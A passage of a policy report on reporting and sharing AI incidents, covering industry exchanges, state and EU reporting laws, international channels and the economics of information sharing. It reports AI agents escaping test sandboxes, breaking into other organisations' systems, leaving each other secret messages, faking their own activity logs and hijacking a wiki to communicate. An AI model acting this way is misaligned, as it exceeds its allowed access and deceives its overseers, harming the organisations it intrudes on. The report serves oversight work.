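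According to Campus Technology, SAFE's reviewers investigating the incident might ask the company to preserve the agent's prompts, the record of its actions, the versions of the model and its safeguards, the credentials it used and a full timeline. They would also check whether a supplier had undermined a protection the company relied on. For example, the program connecting the agent to the company's files might have opened a folder that staff believed was closed. The program's maker could then fix the problem for all its customers, most of whom would never have known about it.

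The draft also suggests remedies for agents that reach real systems by mistake. A company could block an agent's outgoing connections by default, allow it to contact only approved systems, and have it stop automatically whenever the limits of its task are unclear. The first two measures would have kept the freight company's agent away from the warehouse, regardless of the model's behaviour.

Neither exchange could change that inclination, because only the developer can retrain a proprietary model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members of the alliance in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). SAFE could still pass on a report about one of their models, but the developer would not have committed to investigating it. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the alliance and the Forum, and could carry lessons from one exchange to the other if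 the confidentiality rules of both allowed it.

Better rules at SAFE would not remove Anthropic's reason for staying out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about people using open-weight models as weapons and wanted compulsory safety tests for all models, The Stack reported. OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the open letter supporting open-source AI that led to the alliance. Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, was asked why OpenAI was not a member. He replied that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of companies, but did not say whether OpenAI was one of them.

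### Whether existing centres have the expertise

An ISAC's analysts are experts on intruders and may never have had to work out why a model ignored its instructions. Pam Lindemoen of RH-ISAC told a conference in March 2026 that the centres were scrambling to understand how AI could help them analyse and distribute intelligence, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Health-ISAC was looking into whether AI could send out alerts faster and gather public information for its daily reports, according to its *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*. These uses are sensible, but a centre could master them and still be unable to investigate the freight company's agent.

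NIST's workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants, identified some of the difficulties. A model may behave differently when investigators recreate the conditions of an incident, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Tools that monitor networks and devices also may not record an agent's unauthorised actions. An analyst who receives only the network records might see three failed logins but not be able to tell what caused them.

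IT-ISAC can reply that it was writing about criminals and spies who use AI, and that its analysts have the right skills to deal with their attacks. This is a persuasive reason not to build a separate centre for such attacks. The argument does not apply to models that misbehave without an attacker, a problem that became prominent only a year after IT-ISAC made its case. A centre could hire specialists or borrow them from its members, but the people who know a proprietary model best work for its developer. SAFE would have the same difficulty with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, although Nvidia and the French developer Mistral give the alliance more experience of building models than most ISACs have.

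### Who would see the reports

A large membership gives an exchange more incidents to learn from, but more people could leak a report, and members have more strangers to worry about when they write one. A spokesman for IT-ISAC, which then had just over 140 members, told HostingAdvice that members of a much larger group "won't know who they're sharing with anymore". IT-ISAC therefore preferred to expand through partnerships with other organisations. The Open Secure AI Alliance is already about as large as IT-ISAC was then, and the companies waiting for approval could make it several times larger.

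The records SAFE wants are also more sensitive than a list of malicious domains. A full history of an agent's prompts and actions could reveal a company's customers, its prices and the layout of its internal systems. Unlike IT-ISAC, SAFE could also have governments as members. Before letting anyone send the report, the freight company's lawyers would want to know whether a government official could read it.

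SAFE's supporters can answer that an exchange can publish its rules and advice while restricting access to the reports. Pilots who use NASA's scheme report to its analysts, so they do not have to trust every airline. SAFE could likewise let a small staff read the raw records and give everyone else only the conclusions. This would remove most of the risk of leaks, but other members would have to wait for the staff's conclusions, and the staff would need to be independent of the companies whose products they examine.

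An alliance's size is a poor measure of its members' commitment, because a company risks much less by joining than by describing its own failures to competitors. In October Weatherford responded to a suggestion that the alliance was merely symbolic and that its members would not share with rivals. Tech.eu reported that he pointed to the number of participants but conceded that some companies would always ask whether sharing was in their interest.

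### The sponsors' interests

Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs AI models, so it gains when more companies run their own models. Its announcement, *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, devotes far more space to software from Nvidia and other alliance members than to how SAFE would handle a report. Much of this software is free, but if SAFE recommended a particular way of confining agents, a company whose product already worked that way would still benefit.

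The sponsors also have political aims. Weatherford said that Nvidia was trying to "get in front of" the discussion in Washington about regulating open and closed models. Red Hat, which helped to draft SAFE, presents the proposal alongside its case for open-weight models, which it says were critical to dealing with a breach that proprietary models had caused. Red Hat has a point, since Hugging Face did turn to an open-weight model when commercial ones refused to help. But an exchange whose founders already hold a view on which kind of model is safer will have to work harder to convince Anthropic that its findings are fair.

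The move to the Linux Foundation partly answers this objection. It should make it harder for Nvidia to steer the alliance alone, and the foundation has long hosted projects on which competitors work together. But the foundation is not neutral on open models. It set out its own view in July in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*. The draft's ban on control by any part of the industry would mean more if makers of proprietary models held some of the seats on SAFE's governing body and its reviewers could publish a finding against an open-weight model, or against Nvidia's own software, without asking the sponsors first.

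## The case for compulsory reporting and independent investigation

The Forum's exchange, Gold Eagle, IT-ISAC and SAFE all depend on companies choosing to send them reports. Advocates of compulsory reporting think a company shouldn't have this choice, because the failures that outsiders most need to know about are often the most embarrassing ones. They want the law to define which events a developer must report, and someone other than the developer to investigate them.

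The main recent statement of this view is *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, in September 2026. Kara notes that the public learned about the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had broken into, and the developers themselves. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, so Kara concludes that those laws have gaps, both in revealing incidents and in ensuring that anyone learns from them.

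GovAI makes seven proposals. The table pairs each one with an event from 2026 to which it is relevant.

| GovAI's proposal | Relevant event |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI agents reached the internet against the rules in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach |
| Cover training, testing and a developer's internal use | Most of the agents that entered other organisations' systems were taking tests |
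| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases | OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face breach |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which records developers must keep | OpenAI had to search 50 petabytes of data for earlier incidents |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Anthropic found three intrusions because it went looking, which fear of penalties could discourage |
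| Require plans for repairs, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry | OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after adding protections, and agents got out again the next day |

The last proposal would make a reporting law useful to other developers. A developer would report an incident, investigators would establish the cause, and the authority would check the repair and make sure the lessons reached the rest of the industry. This route would be slower than an ISAC, which can send a warning within hours. But someone outside the company would have tested the explanation, and a developer would not need to belong to any exchange to receive it.

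### What the law requires

California and the European Union already have reporting duties for frontier developers, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, has the text of California's law (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, sets out New York's RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice that companies sign voluntarily, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets more exact deadlines.

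| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from tampering with a model's parameters or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | The same | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
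| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities |
| Whether other developers learn of it | Possibly, from an anonymised annual report starting in 2027 | Possibly, from an anonymised annual report starting in 2028 | The rules do not require anyone to tell them |

Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They count harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

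Neither California nor New York requires officials to warn other companies. California officials may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and New York officials may forward one to other government bodies, according to IRMI. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. Their annual summaries must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, which could include the details another developer needs.

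### The Hugging Face breach under each law

Nobody reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage from the Hugging Face breach, so in California only the deception category could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Mission Local (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking the logs looks very much like deceiving the developer.

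KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law's exception for tests covered OpenAI's testing. That is debatable, because the exception is for evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. It is also unclear how anyone would show that faked logs had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR and another research group, Redwood Research, did not publish their findings until later that month. The office also told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

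The governor's office says the state designed the law to be updated. The law requires an annual review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "incident", so legislators would have to take up that definition separately. Since the breach, OpenAI's leaders have called for the law to be strengthened.

New York uses the same definition, so its much shorter deadline of 72 hours would probably have made no difference. If officials did decide that the faked logs counted, OpenAI could not have waited for its investigation to finish. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

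The breach fits the European code much better, because the code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. A company must file its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but that the rules did not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons.

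Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has met the European deadlines. In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another case, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki to send each other messages. A spokesperson would not give the date of the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Next Web also reported that the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover only on 2 August 2026, when the unit responsible had 36 people.

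### Who should investigate

Under the European code, a developer analyses the causes of its own incidents. It must describe the failures of its safeguards, but it decides how hard to look for mistakes by its managers.

OpenAI went further and let METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face breach. The two groups could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the extent of the security failures or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed them. They still established that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But they could not explain why OpenAI carried on testing after its early warnings, and another developer with similar procedures could have learned from the answer.

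An investigator with legal powers could have chosen which dates to examine. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. It also called for compulsory reporting by companies, a voluntary scheme for cases the law did not cover, and a simple way for the public to report incidents.

Some of the alternatives are closer to an audit. Illinois will require independent checks of developers' compliance from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An auditor can establish whether a company follows its own safety rules, but may have no reason to reconstruct a particular accident. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and letting them report misbehaviour by models, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call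 for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Such evaluators might have helped OpenAI in early July, when its leaders misjudged the agents' behaviour.

Investigators would need reliable evidence, which a model's own account may not provide. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They say researchers have no dependable way to minimise this problem. GovAI's proposal on record-keeping would therefore matter even if every developer cooperated. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has a similar concern that a company may have overwritten the evidence by the time it learns of an incident.

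Investigators would also need money. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, put the annual budget of CAISI, the main US testing body, at $15 million. The UK's equivalent has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. New York may have more to spend, as it has opened a university centre, backed by $55 million, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety plans. The centre's announced duties do not include investigating accidents, but its staff could presumably learn how.

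### Incidents beyond the largest models

The California and New York laws apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Matias and Zhang responded to New York's law with an October memo arguing that this threshold is a poor way to decide whose incidents matter. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

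Matias and Zhang's main example is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than OpenAI's failed test. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer might not know, and neither state would require the owners of infected computers to report it.

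The freight company whose agent tried old passwords on a supplier's system would have no duty to report under either law. The model's developer might have to report the incident if it were serious enough, but only after finding out about it.

Matias and Zhang want to extend the duty to everyone who deploys a model, but a hospital or a small software company may not have anyone who can tell a faulty model from a badly configured password system. They recognise that New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend less burdensome reporting systems and strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also point out that no standards exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards, so having more reports would not necessarily make it easier to learn from them. For businesses that only use AI, a short voluntary form would probably produce more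 useful information than the threat of a fine.

### Federal standards in preparation

No federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. According to Delo, bills on incident reporting and on oversight of advanced models have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to notify regulators or set deadlines for doing so.

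The president's Super Intelligence Force discussed the gap on 12 November. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs and the Defense Department's technology lead, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The group also considered how to encourage infrastructure companies to reveal attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. CNA's account, which relies on an administration spokesperson, does not mention a deadline, a recipient for the reports or a definition of an incident. The group only advises the president, so another body would have to make any standards binding.

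A federal standard could still affect the states immediately. Both California and New York let officials accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as their own. Developers could then follow one set of rules instead of several. But the state definitions didn't cover the Hugging Face breach, so a federal standard could be as strict as the state laws and still not cover the next such breach.

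### Exchange between governments

A national reporting law does not help a victim in another country unless someone passes the report on. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal by 12 August. If it had treated the case as a serious breach under the European code, it would have had to report it to the AI Office by 17 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the code's reporting rules would not have required the AI Office to alert the Australian government.

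The United States and China have agreed to set up one such link. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the summit, economic officials had discussed early warnings of possible threats at meetings in New York, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported.

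Neither government explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would operate or which agencies would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which drew on the Russian broadcaster RT. Trump said that he would not share American advances in AI with China. This need not prevent warnings, since a government can report that an agent has escaped without explaining how to build one. But a detailed account of the failure could reveal something about the model, and officials would have to decide how much to say during the incident.

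Lee and Hedlin see a more basic problem in that neither government can count on getting the information it needs from its own companies. The US government lacks a compulsory reporting system. China's government has great power over its technology companies but divides oversight of AI among several agencies, some of which lack technical skills. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal records.

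ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the two governments planned to hold their next dialogue by November. By early December, neither seems to have announced any results from the dialogue or any use of the channel.

Singapore has proposed a less ambitious arrangement that more countries could join. On 28 October its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small pilot in which interested countries and other parties would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. He made the proposal at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, and said participation could remain voluntary, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*.

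Wong wants the pilot to include near misses that existing laws do not cover, and to accept reports from governments and businesses that use AI as well as from developers. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* gave no start date or list of participants, and the proposal does not yet seem to have produced a working exchange. It has some diplomatic support, as more than 20 leaders had already signed a declaration in September calling for shared reporting of serious safety incidents.

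The US government may be hard to recruit. At a conference in Singapore two weeks before Wong's speech, UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said ad hoc arrangements were not enough for sharing incidents. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, told the same conference that countries could not turn cybersecurity over to slow international institutions, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. His government might prefer a small voluntary pilot to a UN body, but if it didn't join, the pilot would have to rely on American developers to report directly.

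OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in October that the company supported reporting rules set by legislation or regulation and wanted them to lead to international standards. But he did not commit OpenAI to a deadline for notifying Singapore, and said it was waiting to see whether the government would set one. According to The Straits Times, he explained that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know immediately.

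### The Frontier Model Forum's reply

The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to spot and companies more guarded. Both objections apply directly to GovAI's proposal on near misses. The Forum adds that if a law defines incidents vaguely, each company will interpret it differently and officials won't be able to compare the reports. It also warns that deadlines can force companies to submit unreliable reports if they are set as though the cause were already known.

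Under the European code, companies report different information at different times, which avoids the problem with deadlines. The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the model involved and the company's response. The analysis of the causes can come later, and the final report is due no later than 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

The number of reports is a bigger difficulty for GovAI, because no agency could look into each of the tens of thousands of questionable cases that came up this autumn. A narrower rule might require an individual report whenever an agent reaches a system outside the limits its developer has set. That would cover OpenAI's escape in late May and the intrusions that followed, but not a model that lies about having finished a task. Developers could report less serious cases as totals. California already requires large developers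 to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and could ask for these totals at the same time.

A legal duty to report could make companies less candid with each other, depending on what triggers it. A company has a reason not to warn competitors if sending the warning creates the duty. If the incident itself creates the duty, the company must report it either way and gains no legal advantage by withholding it from the exchange.

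Compulsory reporting is more awkward for the company that receives the warning. Under a broader law with New York's deadline, Anthropic might have had 72 hours to report the three incidents it found in July, and a more cautious company might have decided not to search. The safe harbour that GovAI proposes would be useful here, because a government could promise more lenient treatment to companies that search promptly after a warning and report what they find.

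### How reports and warnings could support each other

The escape of OpenAI's agents in late May shows how a regulator and a peer exchange could divide the work. OpenAI's engineers could have used the exchange to tell other developers that day how the agents had reached the internet and what traces to look for. The company could then have sent the regulator a formal report within five days. If a second company had reported a similar incident, the regulator would have seen a pattern that neither company could see alone. It could then have asked the exchange to alert its members and directly contacted developers outside the exchange, such as xAI.

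Investigators could send their findings back to members through the same exchange. If they concluded that agents were exploiting a particular weakness in test environments, members could write a test for this behaviour and run it on their own models. The results would help regulators decide which near misses deserve an individual report in future.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of reporting in nine safety-critical industries, likewise considers voluntary channels alongside compulsory thresholds. It also distinguishes systems run by regulators from those run by agencies without regulatory powers. Such an agency could receive reports of near misses while a regulator handled serious incidents, which would partly address the Forum's concern about candour.

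California already has some of the connections needed to share information from AI incident reports. The state cybersecurity centre's web page for these reports, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, also offers California's public bodies free membership of the MS-ISAC. If a developer reported an agent that was breaking into government websites, the centre could remove the developer's name and send the technical details to the MS-ISAC, whose members could check their own systems. SB 53 does not require the centre to do this, and the centre might never receive the report under the present reporting threshold.

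## Does sharing make members safer?

People who want an exchange for AI assume that companies become safer when they learn about each other's failures. But a company might read a competitor's warning and spend less on its own testing, or it might collect warnings for years and never send one. Economists began to model these possibilities soon after the first ISACs opened, and US auditors have examined an exchange that the government has run since 2016.

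### What sharing does to security spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect one set of data, such as customer records. Firm 1 loses an amount L₁ if someone breaches its data. It can lower the probability of a breach, P, by spending x₁ on security, though each extra dollar helps less than the last. It also benefits from part of what firm 2 spends, x₂. That part is θ₂, the portion of its security information that firm 2 shares. Firm 1 chooses x₁ to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

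P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

The two firms in this model do not compete, so neither gains when the other is breached. Gordon and colleagues made this assumption to test whether sharing would have problems even without competition.

In the simplest version, information from a partner is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million alone, and each shares a quarter of what it learns. Each will then spend $8 million, because a quarter of the other's $8 million makes up the $2 million difference. Both firms save money but are no safer than they would be without sharing.

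Security can also improve. In another version, the probability of a breach is 1/((x₁ + 1)(θ₂x₂ + 1)), so a partner's information multiplies the effect of a firm's own spending. If a breach would cost each firm 100 units and each shares three-quarters of its information, each firm's spending falls from 9 units to 4 and the probability of a breach falls from 10% to 5%. With a third formula, spending falls from 1.70 units to 1.56 and the probability of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. Each firm accepts the extra risk because it saves more on security than the risk adds to its expected losses.

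Sharing therefore makes each firm in this model better off, but not always more secure. That gap matters more for AI developers than for the firms in the model, which bear the losses from their own breaches. When OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the Australian government had to deal with the intrusion. A developer that counted only its own losses could respond to a competitor's warning by testing less, and other people would bear much of the added risk.

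These results also assume that someone can make the firms share. When Gordon and colleagues let each firm choose how much to share, both chose to share nothing. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2 cuts its own spending and has less useful information to send back. So firm 1 does better by sharing nothing, even though both firms would gain from full sharing.

### A free-rider problem with six members

Suppose an exchange has six members. A member that sends a report loses 3 units in staff time, legal review and embarrassment, and each of the other five gains 1 unit from reading it. The group gains 2 units overall, but the sender is worse off.

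If all six members send a report every month, each loses 3 units, gains 5 and ends the month 2 units better off. But a member that stays silent while the others send reports keeps the whole 5. All six have the same incentive to stay silent, and if they all do, nobody gains anything. The table shows one member's result for a month in which the other five send a report.

| Arrangement | If the member sends a report | If it stays silent |
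|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 2 | 5 |
| Only members that send a report can read the others | 2 | 0 |
| Each recipient pays the sender 0.7 units per report | 2 | 1.5 |
| No special rules, and each recipient also wins 0.2 units of business from the sender | 2 | 6 |

Members that deal with each other every month can have a reason to keep sharing even if no rule requires it. Suppose they all stop sharing for good once one of them stays silent. The silent member gains 5 units this month and nothing afterwards, whereas it would have gained 2 units every month by continuing to send reports. Sharing is better for it if it values each month at least 60% as much as the month before. With the rivalry in the last row, that figure rises to about 67%.

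The members must also be able to tell when someone is withholding information. If they take three months to notice, sharing is in a member's interest only if it values each month at least 84% as much as the one before. Developers could easily take that long, since a silent competitor might have nothing to report. A company that expects its next model to put it far ahead may also place little value on next year's warnings.

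Limiting access to contributors works at once in the example, but an exchange that starts slowly could collapse, because a member breaks even when three others send reports and loses when only two do. Members could also keep their access by sending something trivial. And shutting out a company that has sent nothing leaves its users exposed to attacks that the other members already know about.

Payments have similar problems, because someone has to judge what a report is worth. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that other members suffer, then paying it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those others would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the ideal amount on security. On average, members that behaved ideally would pay nothing. The centre would have to verify every loss and know how well each member's defences worked. Banks might accept that, but six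 AI developers would probably struggle to price a jailbreak that nobody has used yet.

It may be easier to reduce what a member loses by sending a report. If confidentiality and legal protection cut that loss from 3 units to 1, a member would need to value next month only 20% as much as this one for sharing to be worthwhile. Members need little encouragement to send a report when they lose almost nothing by it, as with a warning about someone copying members' models.

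### When the members compete

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that competition can encourage firms to share, although the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists the fear of helping competitors among the reasons firms don't. Gal-Or and Ghose modelled two firms with similar products. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then both set their prices. A firm that shares more runs a greater risk that news of its breaches will leak and drive customers away. Its competitor can reach the same level of security for less money, and customers trust the competitor more because it is learning from the sharing firm's experience.

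A firm can gain from helping a competitor in this way because a competitor with more demand for its product can raise its price, which lets the first firm charge more too. This is most valuable when the products are close substitutes, because a price war would then do the most damage. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, when one firm shares more, the other also shares more and spends more on security, whereas firms in Gordon and colleagues' model spend less. Gal-Or and Ghose also found that both firms share more if one commits before the other decides.

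All of this holds only if sharing increases demand. If it puts customers off, neither firm shares anything. The incentive to share is also weaker when security costs grow with sales, because a warning that lowers a competitor's cost per sale lets the competitor cut prices.

AI developers probably don't meet these conditions well. Monitoring an AI model takes computing power for every request, so a developer that shared a cheaper way to do it could help a competitor undercut it. Customers also have little reason to trust a company more for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, which has reported improvements without describing any. And part of the firms' gain in the economic model comes from charging customers more, which is an unattractive argument for an exchange. Even in the favourable case, the firms share less than would be best for society.

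### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

The best evidence about how organisations behave comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary service that CISA runs. It sends participants indicators of attacks in the STIX format without naming the source. Federal agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners can take part. The 2015 Act required regular reviews, so the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has reviewed the service almost from the start. The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

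| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Very few participants contributed anything in the early years. Only 2 of 188 sent indicators in 2017 and 9 of 252 in 2018, according to DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). The free-rider example predicts roughly this result, but there were causes besides selfishness. Some participants had technical trouble sending indicators, and smaller organisations lacked the staff. Some federal agencies later told CISA that they had nothing original to offer.

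The volume of indicators has depended on one or two large contributors. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million stopped in 2022. The Record reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system. In 2024, one private cybersecurity platform supplied 89% of the indicators in one of the service's two main collections and 83% in the other. It added more than 4 million to each. Many of these may be counted twice, because the yearly total adds the collections together.

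Even the number of indicators is uncertain. CISA told DHS OIG that it had risen by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020. OIG could not confirm this because CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and the documents they provided were incomplete and contradicted each other (*Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2022).

Many users did not find the indicators very helpful. In the 2020 review, 11 of 17 participants said they lacked the background needed to decide what to do, while 5 called the programme effective or helpful. Participants in the 2022 review also complained of false alarms, some involving addresses known to be safe. CISA released an upgrade in March 2022 that scores how well other sources support each indicator. When DHS OIG next asked for opinions, only 10 of the 135 participants it contacted responded, none of them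 a federal agency. Those it interviewed said the service was useful.

Some of this reflects thin staffing rather than the idea of sharing. In 2018 the programme's manager could spend only a fifth of her time on it, and DHS OIG found that nobody worked on it full time. The service now costs an average of $1 million a month to run, or about $114,000 a year for each of the 105 direct participants, though other organisations receive the indicators indirectly.

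CISA's experience with classified intelligence is more discouraging for supporters of a government centre. In 2023 it shared 2,315 classified indicators with a few infrastructure companies, and in 2024 it shared none, because officials had decided that the likely successes didn't justify the cost of technology and staff. A classified briefing could still be very valuable, for example if it warned a developer that a foreign group planned to copy its model.

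Other official reviews have been more favourable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that measures under the 2015 Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between federal agencies and others. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing had improved over the previous two years. It assessed whether agencies had adequate procedures, classified information properly and passed it on in time. An agency could meet all these criteria without preventing any break-ins, and none of these reviews estimated how many the shared indicators had prevented.

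### Whether ISAC members suffer less harm

Many firms that gave up on the automated service prefer their own industry's ISAC. A retail ISAC representative told SC Magazine that by the time information is safe to send to everyone through an automated feed, it tends to be old and stripped of detail. Participants told CISA that they could handle many indicators if they could pick out the ones relevant to their industry. An ISAC's analysts can pick these out for them, and members can call with questions.

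This is a good reason to expect ISACs to work better, but no published study seems to compare members' losses with those of similar firms outside. Gordon and colleagues wrote in 2003 that the evidence was mostly anecdotal and called for rigorous studies. They cited a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. The stories in FS-ISAC's annual review are more recent but also anecdotal.

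Simply comparing breach rates between ISAC members and non-members would be misleading. Firms that join probably care more about security than firms that don't, so they might suffer fewer breaches even if the ISAC did nothing. They may also be better at detecting breaches, which would make them look less safe. Counts of alerts, members or calls can't show whether sharing makes members safer, because they would rise if attacks increased as well as if cooperation improved.

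Sharing probably does help banks against attacks that thieves reuse, but nobody seems to know how large the benefit is.

### Aviation

Aviation has a longer record than cybersecurity and a clearer measure of success. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

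The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over running it in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends a report to NASA, whose analysts may call with questions before removing the names. The analysts issue alerts about urgent hazards and put the anonymous reports in a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

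Applied to the six-member example, this scheme reduces what the sender loses by sharing and adds a reward. It also lets individuals decide whether to report. A pilot can report without asking the airline's lawyers, whereas an engineer at an AI company would normally need the company's permission to tell a competitor about a failure.

Since 2007 US airlines have also pooled data from their flight recorders and internal reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. An airline can see whether its planes make unstable approaches at a particular airport more often than other airlines' planes do. By the industry's own estimate, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Most of that fall must have come before the pooled data was of much use. Better warning systems for terrain and nearby aircraft also contributed, as did new rules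 and training, so it is hard to say how much sharing helped.

Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come too close near the airport. The FAA already had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

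### Nuclear power

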